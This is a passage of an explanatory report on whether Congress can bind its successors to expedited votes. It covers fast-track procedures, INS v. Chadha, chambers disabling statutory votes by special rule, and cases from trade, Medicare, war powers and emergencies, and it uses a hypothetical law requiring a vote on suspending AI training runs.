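# Legislative entrenchment and whether a legislature can bind its successors to expedited votes

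## What does it mean to write a future vote into law?

Legislative entrenchment means making a law or rule harder for a later legislature to change than it was to adopt. A legislature can attempt this by requiring a larger majority for repeal, requiring a referendum, or forbidding repeal outright. It can also try to entrench a procedure while leaving the policy open. For example, it can pass a law today that requires a quick yes-or-no vote on a question it expects to face later, such as whether to accept a trade agreement or keep troops abroad. In the United States, this is usually called an expedited procedure, or "fast track". Such a law entrenches the procedure only if a later majority has to hold the vote even when it does not want to.

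The US Congress has enacted dozens of procedures for expedited votes, on subjects from arms sales to nuclear waste, and its experience is the main evidence of how they work in practice. People who want Congress to decide in advance how it would respond to a dangerous AI system could use the same kind of procedure.

### How an ordinary bill reaches a vote, or dies

Most bills never get a vote. An introduced bill goes to the committee that covers its subject, where the chair, a member of the majority party, picks the few bills that will receive attention. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the chair as the committee's main agenda-setter. A bill the chair does not pick dies at the end of the two-year Congress without anyone having to vote against it.

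In the House of Representatives, a bill that survives committee still needs the support of the majority party's leaders to reach the floor. They can schedule it under a shortcut that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but passage then takes two-thirds of those voting. A contested bill usually goes through the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine seats and the minority four. The committee writes a special rule, which is a resolution setting the terms of debate for one bill, and the House adopts it by majority vote before taking up the bill. If the leaders dislike a bill, the committee is very unlikely to write a rule for it.

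Members can bypass the leaders with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. These petitions rarely succeeded in the past, but by November 2026 eight had succeeded in the Congress that began in 2025, according to ABC News in *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026). The process is still slow, because a completed petition must wait at least seven legislative days (roughly, days when the House sits), and the Speaker has two more to act once a signer calls it up.

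The Senate gives its minority much more power. The 100-member Senate must first agree to take up a bill, and on most questions no rule lets a simple majority end debate. Senators can therefore filibuster a bill by prolonging debate, or threatening to, so that the final vote never comes. Ending a filibuster requires cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if 60 senators agree, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The motion to take up a bill and the bill itself can each require cloture. Greene reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (2026) that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, which is enough to confirm nominees but not to pass most legislation alone. Mesa notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (2026) that 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support.

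Both chambers must then pass the same text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or "Fast-Track" Legislative Procedures* (2015), most members usually regard this slowness as a virtue because it keeps badly examined bills from becoming law. Congress creates an expedited procedure when it decides in advance that some class of decision cannot wait. For example, the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 limits debate on reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, so they can't be filibustered and 51 senators can pass them.

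### The five parts of an expedited procedure

An effective procedure has to remove each of these obstacles in turn. The Congressional Research Service, in *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* (2003), lists five provisions that do so:

1. The committee has a fixed number of days in which to send the measure back to its chamber.
2. A committee that misses the deadline loses the measure, either automatically or after a quick majority vote to discharge it.
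3. The measure is privileged, so a member can bring it to the floor without the leadership's consent.
4. Debate has a strict time limit, and members may not offer amendments.
5. Each chamber deals promptly with an identical measure that arrives from the other.

About half of these laws also specify the exact wording of the resolution, with blanks for a date or a country, so that nobody can dispute which resolution qualifies.

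Section 151 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers bills to carry out trade agreements, has all five parts. It also requires a final vote in each chamber within 15 session days after the committee has reported the bill or been discharged from considering it. The Congressional Research Service concluded that opponents probably could not prevent that vote while the procedure applied. They could still defeat the bill, since the procedure is meant to bring members to a decision without determining the outcome.

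Few statutes are so thorough. The Congressional Research Service compared 54 sets of procedures in *Expedited Procedures in the House* (2015) and found that more than a quarter let a committee kill a measure by doing nothing. Under the Arms Export Control Act, for example, a resolution to block an arms sale becomes privileged in the House only after the committee has reported it, so until then it has no advantage over any other unreported bill. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which concerns the use of US forces abroad, sets the committee a deadline but provides no way to discharge a committee that ignores it.

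Discharging a measure from committee also does not guarantee a vote if the measure then has no way to the floor. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 discharges a House committee from considering a resolution approving a waste site after 60 days, but only a member whom the Speaker recognizes may then call up the resolution. A Speaker who wants to avoid the vote can therefore keep the resolution off the floor, and the Act provides no motion for the House majority to force a vote.

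Amendments can also block a measure, though less obviously. Suppose majorities in both chambers favor a measure, but the Senate changes one sentence. The chambers have now passed different texts and must negotiate, and no statute can make them agree. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 addresses this by requiring negotiators to report back in disagreement if they cannot settle their differences within 48 hours, but it does not provide for what happens after that.

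The rule on the other chamber's measure matters when time is short. If the House passes its resolution on the last permitted day and the Senate passes its own identical one, neither resolution has passed both chambers, so nothing can go to the president. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act avoids this problem by automatically substituting the Senate's resolution when the House takes its final vote.

Leaving aside that last safeguard, the Congressional Research Service counted roughly a third of the 54 procedures as complete. It thought most of the gaps were deliberate. For example, two trade bills of the late 1990s applied the full Section 151 procedure to trade agreements, but they fast-tracked resolutions on how long the president could keep making such agreements only if the committee chose to report the resolution. The committees behind the bills evidently wanted speed for the resolutions they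 liked and a veto over the rest. Readers therefore have to check each part of a "fast-track" law to know whether it secures a vote.

Even under a complete procedure, members can usually avoid voting on the measure itself by voting against taking it up. That vote is recorded and its meaning is obvious, so the public learns more than it does when a bill dies in committee. Good drafting also preserves each chamber's power to change its own rules.

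### Which resolutions the president can veto

The president's role depends on the type of measure being expedited. A joint resolution, like a bill, passes both chambers and goes to the president, who may sign or veto it. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the president and does not make law. A simple resolution involves only one chamber.

For half a century, Congress delegated powers to executive officials but kept the right to cancel particular uses of them by simple or concurrent resolution, without the president's consent. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a count of 295 such provisions in 196 statutes, adopted between 1932 and 1975.

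Jagdish Chadha came to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because of extreme hardship, using authority that Congress had given to the attorney general. The statute let either chamber reverse that decision by passing a resolution before a deadline. If neither did, the government had to cancel the deportation proceedings. On December 16, 1975, three days before the deadline, the House passed a resolution against Chadha and five other people. It did so without debate or a recorded vote, and members had not seen the text in print.

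The Supreme Court held this one-chamber veto unconstitutional by seven votes to two. The House's resolution had overruled the attorney general and changed Chadha's legal position, which would have required a new law without the veto provision. The Court reasoned that a resolution with that effect is legislation, which the Constitution allows only if both chambers pass it and present it to the president. As the Court pointed out, James Madison worried in 1787 that Congress might escape the president's veto by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", and the Constitution's drafters added a clause to prevent it.

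*Chadha* did not outlaw expedited procedures. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1982 that Congress may use a resolution of disapproval to expedite action if both chambers pass it and it goes to the president, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Congressional Procedures Enacted in Law* (2017). Congress has since rewritten several statutes to require joint resolutions, as noted in *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law*, a chapter of the House's current rules manual. The War Powers Resolution, however, still provides for a concurrent resolution to end military action. Forte's *Presentment of Resolutions* records that proposals to substitute a joint resolution failed and that many in Congress maintain the law remains in force.

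Before 1983, a majority of one chamber could sometimes undo an executive decision. Now both chambers must pass a resolution, and the president, whose own administration will usually have made the decision, must sign it. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto when every member votes. An expedited procedure can bring the resolution to the floor on time, but it cannot reduce the number of votes required.

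### Three promises that are easy to confuse

A law about a future decision may provide that a vote will be held, that a policy will stay in force, or that a policy will take effect without a vote. The simplest way to tell these apart is to ask what happens if Congress does nothing.

Congress can break a promise to hold a vote by doing nothing. The Trade Act's 15-day requirement has no effect if neither chamber votes by the fifteenth day, and a trade agreement does not become law merely because Congress missed the deadline.

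When a legislature promises that an existing policy will last, its successors can keep the promise by doing nothing, because an ordinary statute stays in force until it is repealed. In *Chadha* the Supreme Court held that Congress must live with a power it has delegated until it changes or withdraws that power by legislation. Opponents of the policy therefore have to get a repeal through committees, past a possible filibuster and past the president, so all the obstacles that stop ordinary bills also protect the law. A legislature that adds a clause forbidding repeal is trying to take the decision away from later majorities altogether.

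A legislature can keep a promise that a policy will take effect without a vote by doing nothing. This depends on the statute's default outcome, which is what happens if the legislature does not vote. Chadha would have been allowed to stay if neither chamber had acted for three more days. Many laws that let Congress review executive actions work the same way, and the action goes ahead if Congress has not blocked it by the end of the review period. Congress used a default of this kind to close military bases.

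The requirement that "Congress shall vote within 30 days" can have opposite results, depending on what happens if Congress doesn't vote. Opponents of an executive action gain from delay if the action must wait for approval, but they need the vote if it goes ahead unless Congress disapproves.

### An invented example: the AI emergency law

Suppose that Congress, worried about a defined danger from advanced AI, passes an emergency statute by 300 votes to 135 in the House and 70 to 30 in the Senate, and the president signs it. The statute sets up an expert body. If that body certifies that the danger has arisen, both chambers must vote within ten days on a joint resolution whose text is already in the statute. The resolution would suspend certain training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, for 90 days. Suppose also that the statute includes all five parts of a complete expedited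 procedure.

Ordinary procedure could hardly meet that timetable. A discharge petition in the House might take nine legislative days after its last signature. In the Senate, a minority could make cloture take up most of the ten days or, with 41 votes, block a decision. Under the emergency law, a simple majority in each chamber can pass the resolution.

The law provides for a vote on suspending training. The expert body's certificate starts the deadline for that vote but doesn't itself suspend anything. If the chambers miss the deadline or vote no, training continues. If they vote yes on the tenth day, the president still has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act, so the suspension might begin about three weeks after the certificate, or never if a veto stands. The 300 representatives and 70 senators who passed the law would be enough to override that veto, but they voted only to hold a vote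 on a suspension. Neither they nor their successors have promised to support one.

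## Why can each chamber set aside a voting procedure that a law prescribes?

The AI emergency law in the example gives both chambers ten days to vote. Either chamber could still cancel its own vote by a simple majority, without asking the other chamber or the president and without changing the law's text. This power comes from the Rules of Proceedings Clause in Article I of the Constitution: "Each House may determine the Rules of its Proceedings".

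The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 did not debate the clause. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Rules of Proceedings Clause* (2025), Paul Taylor suggests they already accepted that a legislature governs itself. Colonial assemblies had defended that principle against their governors. In 1705, for example, the Massachusetts House kept working with the Speaker it had chosen after the governor refused to approve him. The clause gives the power to each chamber separately, so the House can change how it debates and votes without the Senate's consent, and the president cannot veto the change.

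### The reservation clause

Congress usually acknowledges this power in the statutes that create expedited procedures. The National Emergencies Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives reprints in its rules manual, is typical. It requires each chamber to consider every six months whether to end an emergency declared by the president, and it sets deadlines for the committee and the floor vote. In a reservation clause, Congress states that it enacted these deadlines "as an exercise of the rulemaking power" of the two chambers, which makes them part of each chamber's rules. Congress also states that it acted "with full recognition of the constitutional right of either House to change the rules". Each chamber may therefore alter its own part of the procedure whenever it likes, just as it could alter its other rules.

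Many other statutes contain nearly the same words, including a 1995 law on unfunded mandates that appears in the U.S. Code's *Exercise of rulemaking powers* (2003).

The voting deadlines in such an Act are rulemaking provisions, parts of a statute that Congress enacts as a chamber's rules and that the chamber may change alone. The rest of the Act is ordinary law. The House can therefore drop its own deadline for voting on an emergency, but it can't end the emergency by itself. Likewise, it could cancel its vote under the AI emergency law but could not abolish the expert body or withdraw the certificate.

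Some statutes also let a chamber set aside their deadlines by a recorded vote. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution and the chamber must vote within three calendar days after that, "unless such House shall otherwise determine by the yeas and nays". The yeas and nays are a recorded vote, so the public can see which members chose to skip the deadline. The War Powers Resolution has this exception but no reservation clause.

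### Why the procedures need renewing every two years

According to the U.S. House of Representatives, statutory voting procedures "technically are Rules of the House", whether or not Congress expressly described them that way. Each House lasts two years, and its rules expire with it.

The House once tried to make its rules outlast it. In 1860 it adopted a rule that its rules would govern "the present and succeeding Congresses" unless a later House ordered otherwise. *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 5*, a compilation of House rulings, records what followed. In 1875 Speaker Michael Kerr ruled that no earlier House could take away a new House's right to adopt its own rules. Within a few years, members were again assuming that the old rules carried over. Speaker Thomas Reed, who wanted to stop the obstruction that the old rules protected, ended the practice in 1889. The House worked under general parliamentary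 law until it adopted a new code in February 1890. If the 1860 rule had bound the new House, the minority could have used the old rules to obstruct the adoption of new ones.

Under section 59 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, a law passed by an earlier Congress cannot control a new House's power to make its rules. Statutory procedures do not govern a new House until it adopts rules that include them, according to a 1971 precedent.

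Expedited procedures therefore remain in force in a new House only if it chooses to keep them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 5* (2025) kept them on January 3, 2025, by readopting the previous rules "including applicable provisions of law". The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) describes readoption with amendments as customary. Under the House's own interpretation of its powers, the members who take office in January 2027 could omit the reference to provisions of law, or keep it and exempt one procedure.

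### How a special rule switches off a vote

A majority that wants to avoid a vote doesn't have to wait for a new Congress. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' guide to its practice, the Rules Committee may at any time report a resolution "varying (or disabling)" a statutory procedure.

Suppose the expert body issues its certificate and the ten days begin, but the House majority's leaders do not want to vote on suspending AI training. They can ask the Rules Committee, which their party controls, to write a special rule. The rule needs only one sentence providing that the part of the emergency law that governs House consideration shall not apply to any resolution about this certificate. The same rule can also cover other business.

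The special rule then goes to the floor, where opponents have few ways to delay it. Under the version of the House rules that Hinds printed, the Speaker could allow one motion to adjourn but no other delaying motion until the House had dealt with the committee's report. The House adopts the special rule by a majority of those voting, which is 218 if all 435 members vote. The special rule is a simple resolution, so it takes effect without approval from the Senate or the president.

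After that, the resolution to suspend training is no longer privileged in the House. The committee can hold it past the deadline, and supporters cannot use the emergency law to discharge the committee. They could still start a discharge petition, but that would probably take too long. The Senate's deadline would still apply, but a Senate vote alone could not suspend training.

Legally, the special rule replaces one House rule with another without repealing the statute. It can change only part of a procedure. Under a 1981 precedent, the Speaker continues to apply any statutory terms consistent with the special rule, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The leaders could therefore postpone the vote and keep the emergency law's limit on debate.

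The House can use the same power to strengthen a procedure. At the start of each Congress since 2019, it has protected motions to discharge war powers measures from a motion to table, which would kill them without a direct vote.

The House can change its rules at any time, but individual members cannot demand an immediate vote on a change. In 1887 Speaker John Carlisle ruled that the House's power over its rules includes the power to regulate how it changes them, and the rules sent such proposals to the Rules Committee. The leaders who control the committee therefore largely decide when the House changes its rules. If they want an expedited vote to happen, opponents will find it hard to set aside the procedure that requires it.

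### Why courts rarely intervene

Members who lose the vote on a special rule are unlikely to get help from a court. The leading case, *United States v. Ballin* (1892), arose from Speaker Reed's campaign against obstruction. Members had been blocking business by staying silent during votes, so that too few voted to make a quorum, the minimum number the House needs to act. In 1890 Reed began counting members who were present but silent.

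The Supreme Court upheld this, holding, as Hinds records, that a chamber's rules may not ignore the Constitution or violate fundamental rights, and must bear a reasonable relation to their purpose. Within those limits, the chamber's power is "absolute and beyond the challenge of any other body or tribunal". The Court also called the power continuous, meaning that a chamber does not use it up by exercising it once. A House that has agreed to an expedited vote can therefore still change its mind.

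The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard a dispute over a statutory voting procedure in *Metzenbaum v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1982). Congress had set up an expedited procedure for waiving laws that stood in the way of an Alaskan gas pipeline. Once a chamber had considered one resolution on a presidential proposal, it had to wait 60 days before considering another on the same proposal. In late 1981 the Senate passed its resolution by 75 to 19, and the House passed an identical but separate one by 233 to 173. Each resolution had passed only one chamber, so neither could yet go to the president.

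Representative Udall asked the House for unanimous consent to take up the Senate's version, but an opponent objected. The next day, Representative Long proposed a special rule to allow it. Long cited the reservation clause in the pipeline statute and described the special rule as "a temporary amendment to the rules of the House". The House adopted the rule and passed the Senate's resolution by 230 to 188. President Reagan signed the resolution five days later.

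Several members of Congress, states and consumer advocates argued in court that the new law was invalid because the House had ignored the 60-day wait. The D.C. Circuit refused to decide whether the House had done so. It relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain questions to the branch that the Constitution puts in charge of them. The judges reasoned that the rules bound the House "only by its own choice", so a court should defer to the House's understanding of them. They also feared that members who lost a vote would otherwise go to court over every alleged breach of the rules.

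In that case, the House had used a special rule to vote sooner than the statute allowed. A member suing because the House had cancelled a vote would find it harder to win. The court would have to order the House to hold the vote, which would intrude on its proceedings more than striking down a law would.

Many challenges would fail before that point because the challengers lack standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy. Most citizens suffer no direct injury from a chamber's rules. Taylor notes in the Heritage Foundation essay that litigants have often challenged the Senate filibuster, but no court has reached the merits. The Supreme Court has suggested that legislators might have standing if a rule "completely nullified" their votes, but no challenge to a chamber's rules has yet met that test. Losing a vote does not meet it, and opponents of a special rule have had a chance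 to vote against it.

*Interpreting by the Rules*, an article in the Texas Law Review, finds that Congress often breaks its own rules with impunity. It suggests that the separation of powers might keep courts from enforcing those rules even if the Constitution had no Rules of Proceedings Clause.

### When courts do step in

Courts are more willing to act when a breach of the rules harms someone outside Congress. Taylor gives two examples. In *United States v. Smith* (1932), the Supreme Court took a case about the Senate's attempt to reconsider a nominee it had already confirmed, because the dispute affected someone who was not a senator. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Court heard a challenge to a perjury conviction based on testimony to a House committee. The committee had lacked the quorum its rules required, and the defendant's fundamental rights were at stake.

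A court may decline to apply a chamber's rule if the rule is unclear, even when someone outside the chamber brings the challenge. In *United States v. Rostenkowski* (1995), the D.C. Circuit refused to interpret an ambiguous rule, because choosing a meaning would have amounted to writing the rule for the chamber.

These exceptions offer little help to someone who wants an expedited vote. Christoffel faced punishment for a crime, whereas someone who hoped Congress would suspend AI training has lost only the chance of a new law. Also, if the House has adopted a valid special rule, it has changed its rules rather than broken them.

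Courts can have more influence over the trigger, the event or finding that starts an expedited procedure, as recent litigation over the Congressional Review Act of 1996 shows. The Act lets Congress cancel a federal regulation by joint resolution. The Senate can pass that resolution by a simple majority, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026) explains. An agency starts the process by sending Congress a report on the rule.

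In February 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied this to three waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards. The waivers had not previously counted as rules, but the agency relabeled them and sent them to Congress. Congress passed resolutions canceling all three waivers, and President Trump signed them in June. According to Climate Case Chart's *California v. United States*, California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that the officials had exceeded their authority.

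The U.S. House of Representatives argued in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) that Congress had exercised its rulemaking power when it chose the expedited procedure, so no court could review the choice. The House also relied on a section of the Act that bars judicial review. The judge seemed receptive to dismissing at least part of the case. Atkins (2026) reported in *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* that, at a February hearing, the judge thought some claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court ruling.

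California had more success when it challenged the agency alone. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them granted in 2009. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that relabeling the waivers was an agency action that courts could review, despite the Act's bar on judicial review. She granted California a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues.

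A court could treat the AI emergency law similarly. If an AI company persuaded a judge that the expert body had exceeded its authority, the judge might block the certificate, and the countdown to a vote would never start. People who wanted the vote would have no comparable way to make the House hold it, so litigation is more likely to stop an expedited vote than to secure one.

### What if Congress left the reservation clause out?

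A Congress that wanted to make its promise of an expedited vote harder to escape might omit the reservation clause. That could work only if the clause gives each chamber its power to set the procedure aside, rather than acknowledging a power the chamber already has.

Aaron-Andrew Bruhl, a law professor, calls these provisions "statutized rules". In *Using Statutes To Set Legislative Rules* (2003), Bruhl examined them in relation to entrenchment and the separation of powers. In *If the Judicial Confirmation Process Is Broken, Can a Statute Fix It?* (2007), Bruhl asked whether Congress could pass a law on how the Senate confirms judges, such as one that bans filibusters of nominees or sets deadlines for committee hearings.

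Bruhl asks whether Congress may set a chamber's rules by statute at all before asking how binding such rules are. The Constitution's words "Each House may" could permit a chamber to act alone but leave the two chambers free to agree on a law instead. They could also mean that each chamber must control its own proceedings, which would make such a law improper even if both chambers wanted it.

Long practice supports the permissive reading. The first law in the official collection of federal statutes, from 1789, regulates the order of business when a new Congress meets. It requires the U.S. House of Representatives to elect a Clerk before proceeding to business, but the House has held that it may adopt its rules first. In 1839, however, the law helped deter members from adopting rules before they had taken their oaths.

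Bruhl also separates two objections to statutized rules. Bruhl rejects the first, the entrenchment critique that today's Senate would bind future Senates. The second is that the House and the president would gain influence over how the Senate runs itself, and it applies even before an election changes the Senate's membership. The reservation clause largely answers this second objection, because each chamber can drop the procedure without anyone else's permission.

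The best argument that omitting the reservation clause matters is that a law binds until another law repeals it. Both chambers passed the expedited procedure and the president signed it. If the House could cancel it alone, one chamber would be nullifying part of a federal statute, which Bruhl notes *INS v. Chadha* seems to forbid. Congress could have put the procedure in each chamber's ordinary rules, and it presumably chose a statute because it wanted the procedure to be more binding. On this view, a chamber can set the procedure aside on its own only if the statute includes the clause.

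There is some precedent for holding a chamber to such a law. In January 1877 Congress passed a law for counting the votes in that winter's presidential election, which limited how long either chamber could recess during the count. Two days after it took effect, a member moved that the House adjourn until Friday. Speaker Samuel Randall refused to put the motion to a vote, and ruled a few days later that the House could not do what a law forbade. But Hinds points out that the same House had passed that law, so Randall did not have to decide whether the law could bind a later House.

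The argument that each chamber would keep its power is stronger. In *Chadha*, the House's resolution changed the legal position of a man outside Congress, whereas a special rule canceling a vote regulates only the House's own proceedings. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in that case when it said the rulemaking power "only empowers Congress to bind itself". If statutory procedures bound the House until they were repealed, it would need the Senate's agreement to change how it votes, and the president could veto the change. That would be hard to reconcile with the Constitution, which gives the rulemaking power to "each House". The wording of the reservation clause also supports the argument, since Congress acts in "recognition" of a right that the chambers already have.

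In 1871, Speaker James Blaine faced a conflict between a new law and the House's rules. The law gave the delegate from the District of Columbia a seat on a House committee, but the rules limited the committee to nine members and the delegate would have been the tenth. Blaine did not feel free to appoint a tenth member based on the law, so he asked the House to decide. The House did what the law required by adopting a new rule that created the seat.

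The House has also set aside votes required by the War Powers Resolution, which has no reservation clause. But that statute lets each chamber "otherwise determine" by a recorded vote, which weakens the example as evidence that a chamber can set aside a procedure without a reservation clause.

Many people in Congress consider the matter settled. Writing as the head of a group of House Republicans, Teller (2011) argued in *Article 1, Section 5, Clause 2 of the United States Constitution* that each chamber's power over its rules will always prevail over a statute. According to the House's slightly more cautious manual, an earlier Congress's law cannot control a new House, but the manual also cites the 1877 rulings as examples of the House treating a law passed by the same Congress as binding.

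Leaving out the reservation clause might therefore strengthen the procedure until the next election, while most of the members who voted for it are still in office. It would probably add little after that, when a new majority is more likely to want to set the procedure aside. Even before the election, the Speaker would probably decide any dispute over the procedure, not a court, and the House can overturn the Speaker's ruling by majority vote.

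## What has the House done when it did not want a vote the law required?

Since 1993, House majorities of both parties have used special rules to cancel or change votes required by laws on trade, Medicare, war powers and national emergencies. Their leaders usually had enough support to succeed. But in February 2026, the House rejected a rule that would have kept blocking votes on President Donald Trump's tariffs. Between June and September, it also passed three resolutions against the war with Iran, although most of its Republican majority opposed them.

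### The Colombia trade agreement

On April 8, 2008, President George W. Bush sent Congress a bill to carry out a trade agreement with Colombia. Roll Call's *House Approves Stopping the Clock on Colombia Free-Trade Deal* explains that presidents usually settle the terms of such a bill with congressional leaders before sending it. The Democrats who controlled the House had not agreed to receive this bill. They wanted more negotiation over human rights in Colombia, and they wanted to renew benefits for American workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Under section 151 of the Trade Act, the House had about 60 session days to hold a final vote.

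The U.S. House of Representatives removed that deadline two days later with *H. Res. 1092* (2008), a one-sentence resolution providing that sections 151(e)(1) and 151(f)(1) "shall not apply" to the Colombia bill. Those provisions contain the deadlines and the privileged motion that lets supporters bring a bill to the floor. The limit on debate and the ban on amendments stayed in force. The AI emergency law in the example allows ten days, which would give a majority ample time to do the same.

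The House adopted the rule 224 to 195. Ten Democrats voted against it, nine of them from the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of conservative Democrats, and six Republicans voted for it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi said Bush had abandoned a tradition of consultation and left her no choice. She also said the White House had held all the leverage while the deadline applied, and that the two sides could now talk.

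The Congressional Record's *Relating to the Consideration of H.R. 5724* reprints the debate. Louise Slaughter, the Democrat who chaired the Rules Committee, argued that the rule did not affect the agreement and only let the House decide when to consider it. Another supporter quoted the trade law's reservation clause as authority for the change. Charles Rangel, who chaired the committee responsible for trade, said that few members of either party had any idea what was in the bill.

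David Dreier, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, replied that the law was a bargain in which the administration had to consult Congress at every stage and Congress had to hold a timely vote in return. He said that officials had met with Congress 160 times before and during the negotiations, and had held nearly 450 more meetings since August 2007. If the House could change the rules after all that, he argued, allies would stop trusting American negotiators. Another Republican, Tom Davis, said that without a deadline the leaders would never have scheduled a vote.

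Ike Skelton, a Missouri Democrat, thought the agreement deserved support but voted to suspend the deadline. He expected the House to reject the agreement if it came to a vote without bipartisan support, and hoped the House could still consider it before that Congress ended. A vote to cancel an expedited procedure therefore doesn't reliably show what a member thinks of the underlying measure.

John Boehner, the Republican leader, predicted that the rule would kill the agreement, and Pelosi denied intending that. The 2008 bill never got a vote in the House. Congress approved the agreement in October 2011, after President Barack Obama submitted a new bill.

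### The Medicare funding trigger

Three months after the Colombia vote, the same House switched off a procedure in a 2003 law on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. *Medicare Trigger* (Davis, Davis and Garvey, 2012) describes the procedure. Each year the program's trustees estimate how much of Medicare's spending will come from general government revenue instead of payroll taxes, premiums and other dedicated sources. If they project in two consecutive reports that the share will pass 45% within seven years, they issue a funding warning. The president must then propose a law in response within 15 days of submitting the next budget.

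The law also gives House members a way to force a vote. Committees must report a bill by June 30. If the House has not voted on a qualifying bill by July 30, supporters must wait another 30 calendar days, including five days of session. Any member who favors a qualifying bill can then move to take it from its committee, with the backing of a fifth of the House. A bill qualifies if the budget committee's chairman certifies that it would bring the general revenue share back down.

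Bush sent a proposal in February 2008, after the trustees' first funding warning. On July 24, six days before the deadline, the House voted to disable the procedure for the rest of that Congress. The vote was 231 to 184, according to KFF Health News' *House Approves Delay of Medicare 'Trigger' Measure*. Democrats called the 45% threshold arbitrary and said it would force Congress to cut Medicare or make patients pay more. They also pointed to a Medicare law enacted the week before, which the Congressional Budget Office had found would bring spending below the threshold. Republicans answered that Medicare was becoming insolvent and that Congress had to act. Mike Leavitt, Bush's health secretary, said "parliamentary sleight of hand" would not solve the program's financial problems.

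In January 2009 the new House, which also had a Democratic majority, adopted rules on its first day that disabled the procedure for two more years. Republicans won control in the next election and did not renew the waiver in 2011, so the procedure came back into effect. But Davis and colleagues note that President Obama had sent Congress no proposals under the law by April 2012, although the trustees had issued a warning every year.

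Because Democrats had left the statute itself alone, the next majority could revive the procedure by doing nothing.

### War powers

The War Powers Resolution gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a concurrent resolution directing the president to withdraw forces from hostilities. The House must then vote within three calendar days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures* records departures from this timetable, but in several of them the majority changed the terms of a vote without preventing it.

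In November 1993, for example, after a committee had reported a resolution to withdraw American forces from Somalia, the House used unanimous consent to extend the deadline for a vote by one day, then adopted a special rule. In 1998 it used unanimous consent to postpone a vote on forces in Bosnia to a fixed date. In 1999 it adopted a rule for two opposing measures on Yugoslavia, one to withdraw American forces from the fighting and the other to declare war.

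The Somalia rule also contained a section that made the statutory procedure unavailable for related measures. According to an earlier edition of the House manual, the rules with such sections in 1993, December 2019 and January 2020 also provided for considering concurrent resolutions under the Act. Members could therefore vote on a resolution that the leaders had accepted, but could not use the statute to force votes on others. The current manual lists a similar provision from March 2023.

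The House went further in 2018. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had introduced a concurrent resolution calling for the removal of American troops from Yemen. The Republican majority adopted a special rule that denied it the expedited procedure, according to Roll Call's *House majority rules*. Khanna then introduced an identical resolution, and on December 12 the House adopted another rule, which disabled the procedure for every measure about Yemen until that Congress ended a few weeks later.

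The delay was short because Democrats took control of the House in January 2019. In February the House passed a joint resolution on Yemen, and in April it passed the Senate's version, which President Trump vetoed. The Senate then fell short of the two-thirds majority required in each chamber to override the veto.

### National emergencies

The National Emergencies Act sets the same two deadlines for joint resolutions to end an emergency. Any member can introduce such a resolution, as Wake Up To Politics points out. After the committee's fifteen days, a member can make a privileged motion to take it from the committee. The law protects a minority that expects the president's party to avoid the vote.

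In February 2019 the Democratic House wanted to vote against the emergency Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. It adopted a special rule that brought one resolution to the floor and changed the procedure for any others on the same emergency, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The majority used the rule to control the timing.

Two years later Democrats used a similar rule to avoid a vote. Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, was trying to end the COVID-19 emergency, while President Joe Biden wanted to keep it. On June 14, 2021, the House changed the statutory procedure for one joint resolution, and on June 30 it did so for any measure on that emergency. House leaders had widened the Yemen block in the same way in 2018, after finding that a member could get around a narrow one by introducing another resolution. Roll Call reports that the 2021 rules also spared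 the House from taking up two resolutions the Senate had passed.

Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, after Republicans won the House. Biden signed the resolution despite strongly opposing it. As of March 2025, no other measure to end an emergency had become law, according to a Congressional Research Service count that Roll Call cites. In July 2023 the House agreed by unanimous consent to consider five other resolutions, each about a separate emergency, on a modified timetable.

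Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution told Roll Call that House leaders dislike any procedure that lets ordinary members control the floor, including discharge petitions. Josh Huder of Georgetown University said members of the president's party may not want to oppose a presidential decision on the record or defend an unpopular one.

### How the House stopped the calendar

On February 1, 2025, Trump declared emergencies to impose tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. A joint resolution ending an emergency would also have removed the tariffs based on it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced resolutions on Canada and Mexico on March 6. Under the National Emergencies Act, he could expect to force votes on them before the end of the month.

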